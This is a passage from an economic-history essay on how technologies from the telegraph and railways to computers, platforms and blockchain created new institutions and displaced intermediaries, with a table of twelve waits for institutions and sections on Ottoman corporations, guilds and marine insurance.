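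All these gains arrived within a year, through existing merchants and cotton markets, before the organised futures trading that the telegraph is supposed to have needed. Historians usually date transatlantic cotton futures to 1868 or 1869. Cotton merchants founded the New York Cotton Exchange in 1870, and organised trading grew quickly during that decade.

Engel (2015), in *Buying time*, explains how the cable created a new problem. For the first time, information crossed the world much faster than goods, so a merchant with cotton at sea could watch its price fall and do nothing about it. Futures let him protect himself. If he sells Liverpool futures at 14 pence a pound while his cotton is at sea, and the price is 12 pence when the ship docks, he gets 2 pence a pound less for the cotton than he had hoped but makes 2 pence a pound by buying back the futures. Chicago's futures started a year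 before the cable, so it cannot explain them, but it may explain why cotton merchants wanted futures so soon afterwards.

### Merchants who lost their role

A commission merchant sold goods that still belonged to the producer and kept a percentage. Manufacturers and farmers needed these merchants because they could not judge distant buyers or follow distant prices. The merchants relied on relatives, members of their own religious minority, such as fellow Quakers, and correspondents they had tested over the years with small orders. Lamoreaux and colleagues describe how large wholesalers took over much of this trade in the second half of the nineteenth century. The wholesalers bought the goods outright, ran their own offices across the country and often put their own brand on what they sold, so their reputation replaced the personal connection.

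Pedlars lost out to mail-order companies. Farmers had good reason to distrust a stranger selling clocks from a cart, whereas Montgomery Ward and Sears, Roebuck sent catalogues and promised refunds. Sears at first let factories ship directly to customers, and many orders arrived broken, late or twice. In 1906 it opened a huge warehouse in Chicago, where each department had a 15-minute slot to deliver its part of an order and paid the extra shipping if it was late. This system was a small-scale example of Chandler's hierarchy, and Sears adopted it only after its first arrangement had worked badly.

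Local prices also lost some of their function. Around 1800, a farmer learned what his crop was worth by travelling to a bigger market. Once the telegraph carried Chicago's prices to country towns, grain buyers there could start from the latest quotation and subtract freight and a margin, so local prices mostly reflected information from elsewhere.

The term "commission merchant" has outlasted the job it originally described. American law still calls a firm that takes customers' orders for futures a "futures commission merchant", so someone who searched for the term today might wrongly conclude that the original trade was thriving.

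### Railway shares and Wall Street

The New York Stock Exchange predated the railways, which supplied it with securities to trade. Stockbrokers had signed a trading agreement in 1792 and organised a formal exchange in 1817. The first railway share, in the Mohawk and Hudson, appeared there in 1830. By Chandler's count, investors had put more than $1.1 billion into private American railways by 1859, almost $700 million of it in the previous ten years. No family or local bank could provide such sums, and much of the money came from Europe through New York. Vanderbilt University's *The Rise of Big Business I* also links the railways' demand for capital to the rise of Wall Street.

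The telegraph then widened the market. The stock ticker, which printed prices in brokers' offices, arrived in 1867, and in 1871 the exchange moved from calling out shares one at a time to continuous trading. In *The Infrastructure of Finance*, Handel (2020) dates the spread of Britain's provincial stock exchanges to the railway bubble of 1844 and 1845. He doubts the usual view that faster communication simply made markets more rational, and argues that the new wires brought their own constraints and politics.

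People who bought shares in a distant railway needed someone to tell them whether it was sound. Henry Varnum Poor's manual of railway finances first came out in 1868, and John Moody began publishing letter grades for railway bonds in 1909. These ratings, now standard in finance, came 79 years after the first railway share appeared on the exchange. Investors in the 1830s would have benefited from them but relied on the bankers who sold the bonds.

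### Railway time

Solar noon comes four minutes later for every degree of longitude west, so when Boston's clocks showed noon, New York's showed about 11:48. Such differences mattered little to people travelling by horse. American railways generally ran on the local time of one of their main cities, and by 1883 they were using about 50 different times. A station where several lines met might need several clocks.

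William Allen, secretary of a railway association that coordinated timetables, proposed time zones one hour apart. He urged railway managers to settle the matter before legislators did, since scientists and government officials were already discussing plans. The railways agreed in October 1883 and changed their clocks on Sunday 18 November. Observatories sent the time signal by telegraph. Most large cities adopted the new time at once, though Detroit did not until the next century.

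American railways adopted standard time zones in 1883, 53 years after regular steam services began in the United States but only months after William Allen put his plan to the railway managers. Congress did not make the zones law until 1918. Britain's railways had likewise moved to Greenwich time long before Parliament made it the legal time in 1880. Such a standard is the easiest kind of institution to maintain because, as David argued, nobody gains by departing from it alone.

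### A treaty in Europe, a monopoly in America

*A long engagement* (Gwynne, 2021) traces the telegraph on British railways from a trial in 1837 to its use in controlling trains on a London line in 1840. In continental Europe, governments ran most of the telegraphs, and the lines often stopped at the frontier. A clerk wrote each message down and handed it across, someone translated it if necessary, and another clerk sent it on. Neighbouring states signed treaties to deal with this, and in 1850 Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed a regional union.

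On 17 May 1865, twenty European states signed a convention in Paris that replaced this patchwork. It set common rules, adopted Morse code for international messages and gave everyone the right to use the service. It also created the International Telegraph Union, which got a permanent office in Bern a few years later and is now the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

Britain was not a founder of the union because private companies ran its telegraphs until 1870. The United States was not a founder either, and both countries were still outside the union when the 1866 cable connected them under private agreements. In the United States, Western Union absorbed its two main rivals in 1866 and soon carried most messages. Europe and America both needed a way to pass messages from one network to another. A forecaster in 1850 could easily have identified this problem, but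 would have had to know who owned the wires to predict whether a treaty or a merger would solve it.

### Regulating the railways

Many American towns had only one railway. A company might charge 40 cents to carry a hundred pounds of grain 500 miles to such a town, but 30 cents to carry the same load 1,000 miles on the same route between two cities where it had rivals. Rate wars on the competitive routes could ruin the companies, so they formed pools, agreements to fix rates and share the traffic or revenue. But members cheated, and the courts would not enforce the terms.

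Farmers' movements persuaded Illinois and other midwestern states to set maximum rates in the 1870s. In 1877 the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's power to cap what Chicago's grain elevators charged. But on 25 October 1886, in a case about the Wabash railway, it ruled that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders. This left most long-distance traffic with no regulator. President Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887, just over three months after the ruling.

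The new Interstate Commerce Commission had five members. The Act required rates to be "reasonable and just", made companies publish them, outlawed pools, and restricted charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. In Britain, Parliament had already passed an act against unfair preference in 1854 and set up a specialist commission in 1873.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railway managers welcomed federal regulation because it could steady prices where their pools had failed. Some did, but they did not want the ban on pooling in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and the farmers' campaign for regulation is well documented. The Act looks more like a bargain between several groups than a victory for one.

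The Interstate Commerce Commission opened in 1887, but the Supreme Court held in 1897 that it had no power to set railway rates, and Congress granted that power only in 1906. A forecaster who counted the commission's opening as the start of effective federal rate control would have been 19 years early. Congress deregulated much of the industry in 1980 and abolished the commission at the end of 1995. By then, lorries had broken most of the local monopolies that farmers had complained about.

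## What did computers and the internet create and remove?

Between 1969 and 1977, banks and brokers used computers to build several large shared institutions, usually after the older paper system had begun to fail. The internet then added online platforms, which write and enforce rules for millions of strangers. Forecasts of what would disappear were much less accurate. From 1987 through the 1990s, many people expected cheap communication to move work out of firms and eliminate middlemen. Some middlemen lost their jobs, but larger ones often replaced them, and the number of estate agents grew.

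### The paperwork crisis on Wall Street

In the 1960s, the seller of a share in New York still had to send the buyer a signed and notarised paper certificate. The buyer sent it on to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the change of ownership and issued a new certificate. Wells (2000), in *Certificates and Computers*, reports that a single trade could take up to 68 steps.

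Trading on the New York Stock Exchange grew from five million shares a day in 1965 to more than twelve million in 1968. A forecast the exchange commissioned in 1965 had predicted ten million by 1975. Brokers had spent years hiring salesmen and neglecting the clerks who processed the trades. As trading grew, they ran night shifts, and half the clerks left every year. In May 1968, Lehman Brothers held $473 million of securities whose owners it could not locate. The industry called a trade a "fail" when the seller's broker missed the five-day deadline for delivering the certificate, and by December 1968 fails had reached $4.12 billion.

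From June 1968 until the end of the year, the markets closed every Wednesday so that clerks could catch up. The trading floors coped fairly well. *The Historical Context of Stock Settlement and Blockchain* also emphasises that the bottleneck was settlement, the transfer of the share after the deal.

Brokers then rushed to buy computers, which at first made matters worse. A computer could balance a firm's books but could not correct records that were already wrong, and some firms stopped keeping manual records before the new system worked. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that never worked properly. A firm could lay off clerks when trading fell, but it still had to pay for its computer. Trading fell in 1969 and 1970, and Wells counts over 100 firms, a sixth of the exchange's members, that merged or closed. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* puts the number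 at 160, about half of them mergers.

The failures led to investor insurance. The exchange had a trust fund for the customers of failed members, and it enlarged the fund to $55 million with money it had saved for a new building. But by the summer of 1970 ten insolvent firms needed about $53 million. Senator Edmund Muskie had proposed a federal agency to insure and regulate brokers, and the brokers had opposed it. Once their own fund was nearly exhausted, they drafted a milder version, and Congress passed it in December 1970. The new Securities Investor Protection Corporation covered up to $50,000 per customer if a broker failed, but didn't cover losses from falling share prices. The industry had asked to appoint ten of its twelve directors, but got three seats out of seven.

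The other new institution was a central securities depository, which keeps certificates in one vault and records changes of ownership in its own books. If broker A sells 1,000 Ford shares to broker B, the depository subtracts 1,000 from A's account and adds 1,000 to B's, and no paper moves. The exchange started planning the depository in 1964. Its Central Certificate Service opened in February 1969, stopped taking new deposits in March because of technical problems, and fully resumed only in August. By 1971 its managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75 percent.

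The law was a greater obstacle than the software. Many states required banks and insurers to hold physical certificates, and Wyoming wanted them kept in the state "in a strong iron box", according to *Former DTC Chairman and CEO William F. Jaenike writes about…*. Banks and brokers also distrusted one another. In 1970 the heads of the exchanges and three large banks formed a committee, while members of Congress threatened to put a federal corporation in charge. The committee lobbied state legislatures and pressed the New York Stock Exchange to give up its depository service. DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* also records this second aim. On 11 May 1973 the service became the Depository Trust Company, which its users came to own. DTCC, its parent, valued the securities the company held in 2025 at $114 trillion.

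Computers made the depository practical, but the boom in trading created the need for it. The exchange had its plan three years before the backlogs began, so the crisis mostly weakened the opposition rather than producing the idea. In terms of the formation condition, the brokers' losses increased the benefit of organising, and the threat from Congress made refusing riskier.

### Nasdaq, SWIFT and Visa

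Many smaller companies' shares did not trade on an exchange. Several thousand dealers around the country bought and sold them by telephone, so nobody had a complete record of the day's trades that a clearing house could net. In 1971 the dealers' association introduced Nasdaq, a computer network that showed every dealer's prices on terminals in dealers' offices. Dealers still traded by telephone, but they entered the results into the system, and the first nationwide clearing followed in 1972. *Networked Markets and Mainframe Politics in Wall Street's First Digital Age, 1968–75* recounts that around the same time, regulators began to consider a single national market in which a share would have one price everywhere.

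Showing prices on a screen did not make Nasdaq dealers compete hard. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The gap narrowed a quarter of a century after the screens arrived, following publicity and new rules from the regulator.

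Banks used to send one another instructions for international payments by Telex, a network of connected teleprinters, in free text that a clerk had to interpret. One cross-border payment could take more than ten messages. *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012) traces banks' discussions of a common standard back to the early 1960s. Citibank tried to impose its own, and other banks resisted. In 1971, 68 banks paid for two feasibility studies, and on 3 May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages but holds no money. They based it in Brussels because New York and London were rivals.

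According to its own history, SWIFT went live in 1977 and was carrying more than 120,000 messages a day by February 1979. Its designers made the printed messages look much like Telex messages because member banks still had to deal with banks that had not yet joined. This is another example of David's point that people fit new rules to old ones.

Visa began as BankAmericard, a credit card that Bank of America launched in 1958 and licensed to other banks from 1966. Suppose a customer of bank A spends $100 in a shop that uses bank B. B might pay the shop $97 and then claim $98 from A, which collects $100 from its customer. A keeps $2 for lending the money and risking default, and B keeps $1. But B had an incentive to understate what it owed A, and *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007) explains that the rules let a bank report an average fee that nobody could realistically audit.

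The banks also had to post paper sales slips to one another, because the Federal Reserve refused to clear them as it cleared cheques. One executive saw a warehouse-sized room of slips that a bank could not settle. The licence contracts had no financial penalties for banks that broke the rules, and Bank of America could not change the rules without renegotiating every contract. Other banks feared that Bank of America would take over their territory if the law ever allowed it.

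Dee Hock, who ran the card business of a Seattle bank, persuaded Bank of America to give up control. In 1970 the banks formed National BankAmericard Inc., a member-owned company. Votes depended on card volume, but the design of the board prevented any single bank from dominating it. Members agreed to obey the operating rules "as they now exist or are hereafter modified", so the rules could change without renegotiation. The staff who maintained the rules also judged disputes between banks.

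Stearns notes that the whole system still ran on paper in 1970. Its electronic authorisation network came in 1973, according to Visa, and it took the name Visa in 1976. So the banks built the organisation before the computer network, and they needed the organisation's rules to agree on a network. Members owned Visa until it restructured as an ordinary company in 2007, although Visa Europe remained member-owned for some years longer.

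### Platforms as private rule-makers

Pierre Omidyar started the auction site that became eBay in September 1995. Buyers had to mail money to strangers and trust them to send the goods. Within six months he added a public page where buyers and sellers rated each other. eBay bought the payment service PayPal in 2002, and the company's dispute system eventually handled about 60 million complaints a year, mostly without human staff. One company thus gave buyers protections that merchants in Amsterdam had got from clubs, private custom and courts.

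A good reputation on eBay raises the price a seller can get. Paul Resnick and colleagues sold matched pairs of vintage postcards, one from an established seller's account and the other from new accounts that the same seller ran, and buyers paid about 8 percent more to the established account. However, ratings became less informative over time. Sellers gave bad ratings to buyers who complained, so buyers kept quiet, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis later found that the median eBay seller had a 100 percent positive record.

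The 2008 change also shows how a platform differs from the cooperatives of the 1970s, since eBay's sellers had no vote on its rules, as Visa's member banks did on theirs. A platform can therefore adapt within days, but it can also rank its own products first or raise its fees once sellers depend on it. Since July 2020 the European Union has required platforms to give business users reasons for suspending them and a way to complain. A forecaster in 1995 could have predicted that strangers trading online would need ways to judge reputations, make payments and handle disputes, but would have found it harder to predict that one company would supply all three and that governments would then regulate how it did so.

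### The prediction that markets would replace firms

*Electronic markets and electronic hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1987) applied Coase's reasoning to computers. Buying from an outside supplier usually makes production cheaper, because the supplier can spread its costs over many customers. But coordinating with the supplier adds transaction costs. If computers cut coordination costs everywhere, the advantage of buying grows.

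Suppose a company can make a part for £10, plus £1 to coordinate its own staff. An outside supplier would charge £8, but finding and checking suppliers would cost £4. Making the part costs £11 and buying it costs £12, so the company makes it. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs £10.50 and buying it costs £10, so the company switches. "Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies" (1987) used this reasoning to predict an overall shift toward markets, weakest for products that are hard to describe or that a supplier tailors to one buyer.

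In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and Kambil (1994) compared spending on information technology across American industries with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Industries that invested more later had smaller firms, with the largest decrease two to three years after the investment. Measuring sales is important because a firm that replaced workers with machines would lose employees without handing any activity to the market. The association doesn't prove that computers caused the change, since large companies were also selling off divisions in the 1980s for other reasons, such as pressure from takeovers.

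The trend toward smaller firms did not last. American firms with at least 500 workers employed less than half of private-sector workers in the late 1980s but more than half by 2019. Brynjolfsson returned to the question decades later with Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang, and they found that firms in industries that used more information technology became larger, in sales more than in employment. A summary in ProMarket gives the example of Walmart, which grew by using information technology to manage its suppliers. Cheaper communication also makes it easier to run 4,000 shops from one headquarters.

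The 1987 forecast is also hard to score because platforms combine features of markets and firms. A shopper who buys a lamp from an independent seller on Amazon makes a market purchase. But Amazon may choose which lamps to show first, store and deliver the one the shopper buys, and decide whether to refund it, much as a department store would.

### Counting the middlemen

In the 1990s many people drew the stronger conclusion that middlemen would vanish. In *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Robert Benjamin and Rolf Wigand expected ever cheaper coordination to transform the chain between producer and consumer. Their example was a high-quality shirt that sold for $52.72. The manufacturer received $20.45, and the wholesaler and retailer took the rest. If the manufacturer could sell directly to the customer,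 the price might fall by up to 62 percent. This calculation left out the cost of everything the retailer did, such as holding stock, taking returns and attracting customers, which online shirt sellers have had to pay for too.

Bill Gates made a better forecast in *The Road Ahead* (1995) because he allowed for new intermediaries as well as the loss of old ones. He also expected "friction-free capitalism", but predicted that the network itself would become "the ultimate go-between, the universal middleman".

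Counts of four American occupations and businesses show how uneven the outcome was.

| Intermediary | Around 2000 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agents' jobs | About 135,000 | About 74,000 in 2014 |
| People on the New York Stock Exchange floor | 3,000 | 1,500 in 2010 |
| Bank offices | About 85,000 | Almost 100,000 in 2009, under 80,000 in 2023 |
| Members of the National Association of Realtors | About 770,000 | About 1.5 million in 2024 |

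**Travel agents** lost almost half their jobs before the pandemic. Airlines had paid them a commission of about 10 percent on each ticket. In February 1995 Delta capped it at $50 for a domestic return flight, other airlines followed, and by 2002 the large American carriers had stopped paying standard commissions. Most travellers had not yet used the web when Delta introduced its cap, so airline cost-cutting started the decline and online booking then made it permanent. The remaining agents concentrate on business travel, cruises and complicated trips.

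**Floor traders** almost disappeared. London's floor emptied within months of the start of electronic trading in 1986 (Scott, *Will NYSE traders leave the floor?*, 2006). The change took longer in New York, where floor traders still took part in over half of the exchange's volume at the beginning of 1999, but in less than 10 percent by mid-2007. The exchange also lost business to newer electronic rivals, and its share of American trades fell from over three quarters to a third in four years (Los Angeles Times, *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*, 2010). By 2013, the number of traders had dropped to 700 (Fortune, *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader*, 2013).

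By 2023 only one of 13 American exchanges used human floor traders (University at Buffalo, 2023), and SIFMA's *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* put the human share of trading at 1 to 2 percent of volume. Floor traders may still be useful. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares shares that lost their floor traders when the pandemic closed the New York floor on 23 March 2020 with similar shares elsewhere. The gap between buying and selling prices widened for the affected shares, and their pricing errors grew. The floor reopened on 26 May with a fraction of its former numbers (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020).

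**Bank branches** grew in number for more than a decade after the first online accounts. Cash machines had already made branches cheaper to run, and changes in the law let banks expand across state lines. Branches began to close after the financial crisis, and closures continued as customers moved to their phones. The forecast that online banking would replace branches therefore looked plainly wrong in 2009 and partly right in 2023. The number of commercial banks fell from over 12,000 in 1990 to about 4,000 in 2023, mostly through mergers.

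The number of **estate agents** roughly doubled, although anyone can now browse houses online. This figure counts members, so it rises and falls with house prices, and it overstates the amount of work because many members sell very few homes. But sales without an agent fell from about 14 percent in 2004 to about 6 percent in 2024, which also suggests that the internet did not displace agents. Agents ran the shared databases of homes for sale, and until August 2024 a seller's agent who listed a home there had to offer payment to the buyer's agent. A lawsuit settlement ended that rule, after a jury had awarded home sellers $1.8 billion. Commissions had changed little a year later.

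### The cost of finance

In 2015 the economist Thomas Philippon found that the American finance industry's annual earnings had stayed at around 2 percent of the financial assets it handled for about 130 years, through the telegraph, the telephone and the computer. At that unit cost, banks, brokers and funds that handle $10 trillion of loans, shares and deposits earn $200 billion a year. Finance consists almost entirely of information, so it ought to be the industry where computers saved customers most.

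Some prices fell sharply. Large American brokers stopped charging commission on ordinary share trades in 2019, and index funds cost a few hundredths of a percent a year. But people used the savings to trade far more, and households put a growing share of their money into funds that charged for management. Philippon's figure also depends on how one adjusts for quality, since lending to a new company takes more work than lending to an established one, and his adjustments may miss some improvements. Even so, customers of finance as a whole got little of what forecasters in the 1990s had promised.

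### Smart contracts and organisations without managers

In 2008, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin proposed a way for people to pay one another without a bank, using a shared ledger, the blockchain, that no one party controls. In 2015, Ethereum extended this to smart contracts, programs on the ledger that carry out an agreement automatically. Supporters expected them to replace escrow agents, clearing houses and even companies. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, would keep its money in a smart contract, and the holders of its tokens would vote on how to spend it.

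The first prominent decentralized autonomous organization, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. In June an attacker used a flaw in its code to take about a third of the money. The withdrawal was valid under the program's own rules, and Ethereum's users had no court to appeal to. In July most of them settled the matter themselves by agreeing to rewrite the ledger and return the funds.

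Smart contracts work where everything in the deal is already on the ledger. Two people can swap one token for another in a single step, so neither can default on the other, and exchanges such as Uniswap have handled very large volumes without a broker or clearing house. Other deals need someone to report facts from outside the ledger, and whoever does so is a new intermediary. A program that insures a farmer against drought can pay out automatically, but only after someone reports how much rain fell. The most widely used tokens, stablecoins, keep a steady value because a company holds dollars or government bonds behind them. Two companies, Tether and Circle, issued most of the roughly $300 billion in circulation at the end of 2025.

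DAOs have survived mainly as a way to govern such software. A 2022 study by the data firm Chainalysis found that in ten large DAOs, less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the votes. Like the members of Britain's unincorporated companies, members of a DAO without a legal form may be personally liable for all its obligations. In November 2024 a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that the DAO Lido was an ordinary partnership that included its large investors. DAOs were supposed to replace companies, but since 2021 Wyoming has let them register as limited liability companies.

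Settling share trades seemed an especially promising use for blockchain, since the clearing system dated from the paperwork crisis. But Australia's stock exchange abandoned its blockchain replacement in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. In May 2024 the United States cut its settlement time to one business day, compared with five in 1968, using the existing depository and ordinary databases. Blockchain was supposed to remove the depository as an intermediary, but American Banker's *Inside the DTCC's effort to turn stocks into digital tokens* describes how, by 2026, the depository's parent was using the technology to build a system that turns shares into digital tokens.

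### Which intermediaries lasted

Malone and colleagues were wrong about the overall direction but right about which products would be easiest to trade electronically. A seat on a particular flight and a share in a particular company are simpler to describe than a house or a business loan, and travel agents and floor traders lost most of their work.

Websites now describe houses quite well, so the difficulty of describing them cannot fully explain why estate agents survived. Estate agents also controlled the listings and the rules on payment, whereas travel agents depended on commissions that airlines could cut without asking them. Anyone wanting to bypass the securities depository would have to persuade thousands of banks and brokers to move their records at the same time. A bank can close half its branches and remain a bank because it holds the licence, insures its deposits and bears the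 losses when borrowers default. Intermediaries that passed on information or orders were much easier to displace than those responsible for the result.

Computers also favoured large firms. A broker who lived through the paperwork crisis said that computers enormously increased the business a firm could process but did not reduce its overheads. The cost per unit fell as volume grew, as it had in Chandler's large factories, and the same is true of booking websites. In the mid-1990s Americans had roughly 30,000 travel agency offices to choose from. Online agencies replaced them, and most online agency bookings now go through websites owned by two companies, Booking and Expedia.

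## How often did the needed institution appear, and how long did it take?

In twelve cases from the seventeenth century to the 1990s, the median wait between a technology's first commercial use and the wide availability of a suitable institution was about 25 years, with a range of one to 80 years. The needed institution appeared in all twelve cases, but it is much harder to say how often such institutions appeared overall, because historians rarely write about institutions that nobody built.

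### Twelve waits

The table gives three dates for each case. The starting dates include the first Dutch fleet to Asia, Boulton and Watt's partnership, and 1951, when companies began to sell computers. An institution counts as widely available once most of its intended users can rely on it, and choosing that date takes some judgement. For grain futures the date is 1877, when the Chicago Board of Trade began to publish prices regularly. For company registration it is 1855, when Parliament added limited liability.

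| Institution | Technology in use | First version | Widely available | Wait, in years | Builder | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent share capital, Netherlands | 1595 | 1602 | 1612 | 17 | Federal assembly and company directors | War in Asia used up the money |
| Company registration, Britain | 1775 | 1844 | 1855 | 80 | Parliament | Company boom, then legal reformers |
| Railway Clearing House, Britain | 1830 | 1842 | 1850 | 20 | Railway companies | Customers wanted through tickets |
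| Railway bond ratings, US | 1830 | 1868 | 1909 | 79 | Publishers | No single event |
| Standard time, US | 1830 | 1883 | 1883 | 53 | Railway companies | Conflicting times, fear of legislation |
| Federal control of railway rates, US | 1830 | 1887 | 1906 | 76 | Congress | Court ruling against state regulation |
| International telegraph rules, Europe | 1840 | 1850 | 1865 | 25 | Governments | Messages stopped at borders |
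| Grain futures, Chicago | 1848 | 1865 | 1877 | 29 | Merchants' exchange | Trouble settling earlier contracts |
| Cotton futures, transatlantic | 1866 | 1868 | 1870 | 4 | Cotton merchants | News travelled faster than cotton |
| Securities depository, US | 1951 | 1969 | 1973 | 22 | Stock exchange, then banks and brokers | Paperwork crisis |
| SWIFT | 1951 | 1973 | 1977 | 26 | Banks | Slow, inconsistent Telex messages |
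| Seller ratings, eBay | 1995 | 1996 | 1996 | 1 | One company | Buyers had to trust strangers |

The median wait was 17.5 years for the first version and 25.5 for wide availability. The mean wait for wide availability was higher, at 36 years, because three institutions took more than 75. The cases are not independent, since four of them start from the same railways. Without the three American railway institutions, the median wait for wide availability falls to 22 years.

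Davis and North expected arrangements that need a government to take longest. The four such arrangements here took 17, 25, 76 and 80 years, a median of about 50, while the eight private ones took a median of 24 years. This fits their prediction, but four cases are too few to establish it.

Changing the starting date affects the median more than changing the sample does. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the United Nations' patent agency, dates railways to 1825, the telegraph to 1835 and the internet to 1983. Starting from those years, and from da Gama's voyage, Watt's 1769 patent and the first electronic computers of the mid-1940s, raises the median from about 25 years to about 44.

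One could also measure the wait from when people noticed the problem, which has a fairly clear date in four cases. The Dutch company ran short of ships in 1608, Britain's main lines met in 1838, banks began discussing a common message format in the early 1960s, and the New York Stock Exchange began planning its depository in 1964. From these dates, the waits shrink to 4, 12, about 15 and 9 years. The later starting date gives more precise forecasts, but a forecaster can use it only after the problem has appeared.

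### Missing cases

If four more technologies had needed an institution and never gotten one, the success rate would be 75 percent instead of 100. The median wait would rise from 25.5 years to 41, because a case with no institution counts as a longer wait than any in the table. Eight such cases would cut the success rate to 60 percent and raise the median to 77.5 years.

A fairer sample would start with the problems people complained about at the time and then check what happened to each. American railways faced at least five: clashing timetables, discriminatory rates, investors who could not judge a distant line, accidents on single tracks, and rate wars that ruined companies. People eventually built lasting institutions for the first four. The railways formed pools to stop the rate wars, but the pools failed and Congress then banned them. A list of only the surviving institutions would omit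 the pools.

### The corporation in the Middle East

The best-documented case of an institution arriving late is the business corporation in the Middle East. Kuran (2005) explains in *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law* that classical Islamic law recognised only natural persons, so a business could not own property or go to court in its own name. The Ottoman Empire's first share company with mostly Muslim owners was an Istanbul shipping line, founded in 1851 with 2,000 tradable shares. It had no legal personality, and a creditor of any one shareholder could in principle force it to liquidate. Its main protection was that the sultan was the largest shareholder. The empire did not pass a law of corporations until 1908, more than three centuries after the Dutch East India Company's charter and 64 years after Britain's registration law.

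Kuran argues that Islamic law did not adopt the corporation because two older rules kept businesses small, so hardly anybody asked for it. He rejects the explanation that the law was too rigid to change. Rulers had altered taxes and the inheritance of farmland by decree, and some early jurists had allowed gifts to a mosque, which is not a natural person.

A partnership ended when any partner died, and the law divided the dead partner's estate among many relatives, each with a claim to settle. If each partner has a 3 percent chance of dying in any year, the risk of early liquidation is 6 percent for two partners on a one-year venture and over 99 percent for twenty partners on a ten-year venture. Merchants sensibly chose small, short ventures. According to *Legal Roots of Economic Underdevelopment in the Middle East* (2011), even in the 1850s partnerships usually had two members and rarely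 more than six.

Businesses like these had little use for elaborate bookkeeping or a share market, and a corporation without those would have struggled to attract investors. Rich merchants also put much of their wealth into waqfs, trusts that paid for services such as mosques and schools and gave some protection against confiscation. Judges who supervised these trusts earned income from enforcing the founders' instructions, so they had reason to resist turning trusts into businesses. Some trusts lent money at interest, but they could not merge into anything like a bank.

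Kuran cites more than 4,000 commercial disputes from courts in and around Istanbul between 1550 and 1692. None involved an organisation more complex than those in the classical legal texts. This is good evidence that large firms were absent, though court records cannot show how many merchants would have wanted one. Demand was clear after 1908, and Muslims alone founded 28 of the 58 traded companies that one survey lists for 1908 to 1920. The law may not be the only cause, because a revolution restored the Ottoman parliament in the same year. The number of new non-profit associations in Istanbul also rose from 36 in one decade to 438 in the next.

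The case shows that people can need an institution without asking for one, because an older arrangement can keep the activity so small that the need never becomes visible.

### Guilds that outlived their usefulness

Some old institutions also last long after a technology has given people reason to remove them. Guilds controlled who could practise a trade in a town. Ogilvie (2014) argues in *The Economics of Guilds* that they lasted for centuries because they served their members and the rulers who protected them. Members earned more by keeping competitors out and shared the proceeds with rulers through taxes, loans and gifts. Consumers and excluded workers lost more in total, but each lost too little to organise against the guilds.

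When a German weaver employed a maidservant at his loom in 1669, the town court fined him as much as a maid earned in a year. Most European governments blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on a faster type of loom that their own guilds prohibited. In Normandy, 85 percent of cotton manufacturing had moved to small guild-free areas by 1782. England's new machinery also spread first in towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, where guilds were weak or absent.

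Other historians, notably S. R. Epstein, have argued that guilds helped pass on skills and reward inventors. Ogilvie replies that places with weak guilds, such as Leiden, innovated at least as much as those with strong ones. Industries may have grown in such places partly for other reasons, but Normandy's enclaves are hard to explain unless manufacturers wanted to avoid the guilds.

France abolished its guilds in 1791 and imposed the reform on countries it conquered. Austria, Spain and the Scandinavian countries kept theirs until the 1860s or later, about 90 years after Britain's first factories. Factory technology was available across Europe, so political differences probably explain most of the gap in timing. An institution's age is therefore weak evidence that people still need it.

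### Marine insurance

Merchants in Britain and America both needed ship insurance but ended up with opposite arrangements. *Marine Insurance in Britain and America, 1720-1844* (Kingston, 2005) traces the split to the Bubble Act. In 1720 two groups of promoters offered the king £600,000 for charters. The Act let their two corporations insure ships and barred all other companies and partnerships from doing so, but individuals could still sell insurance. Both supporters and opponents expected the corporations to drive the individuals out.

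Instead, individual underwriters gathered at Lloyd's coffee house in London, where they could pool news about ships, captains and wars. By 1810 the two corporations insured less than 4 percent of the total. Kingston suggests that they were left with the bad risks. For example, if half of all voyages have a 2 percent chance of loss and half have an 8 percent chance, a corporation that cannot tell them apart must charge about 5 percent to cover its losses. A Lloyd's underwriter who knows which captains are careful can offer them 3 percent. The careful captains then leave, and the corporation is left charging 5 percent on voyages with an 8 percent chance of loss.

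American merchants had private underwriters too, but no market as well informed as Lloyd's. Independence freed them from the Bubble Act, and Philadelphia merchants founded the first marine insurance corporation in 1792, just before Britain and France went to war. French attacks on American ships raised the premium for a one-way voyage to the West Indies from 3–6 percent in late 1796 to 25 percent in 1798. The corporations made large profits, and others copied them. By 1810 private underwriting in America had nearly vanished. The same wars increased the number of Lloyd's subscribers from fewer than 200 in 1775 to more than 2,000 by 1801 and led Lloyd's to adopt formal rules and a network of agents.

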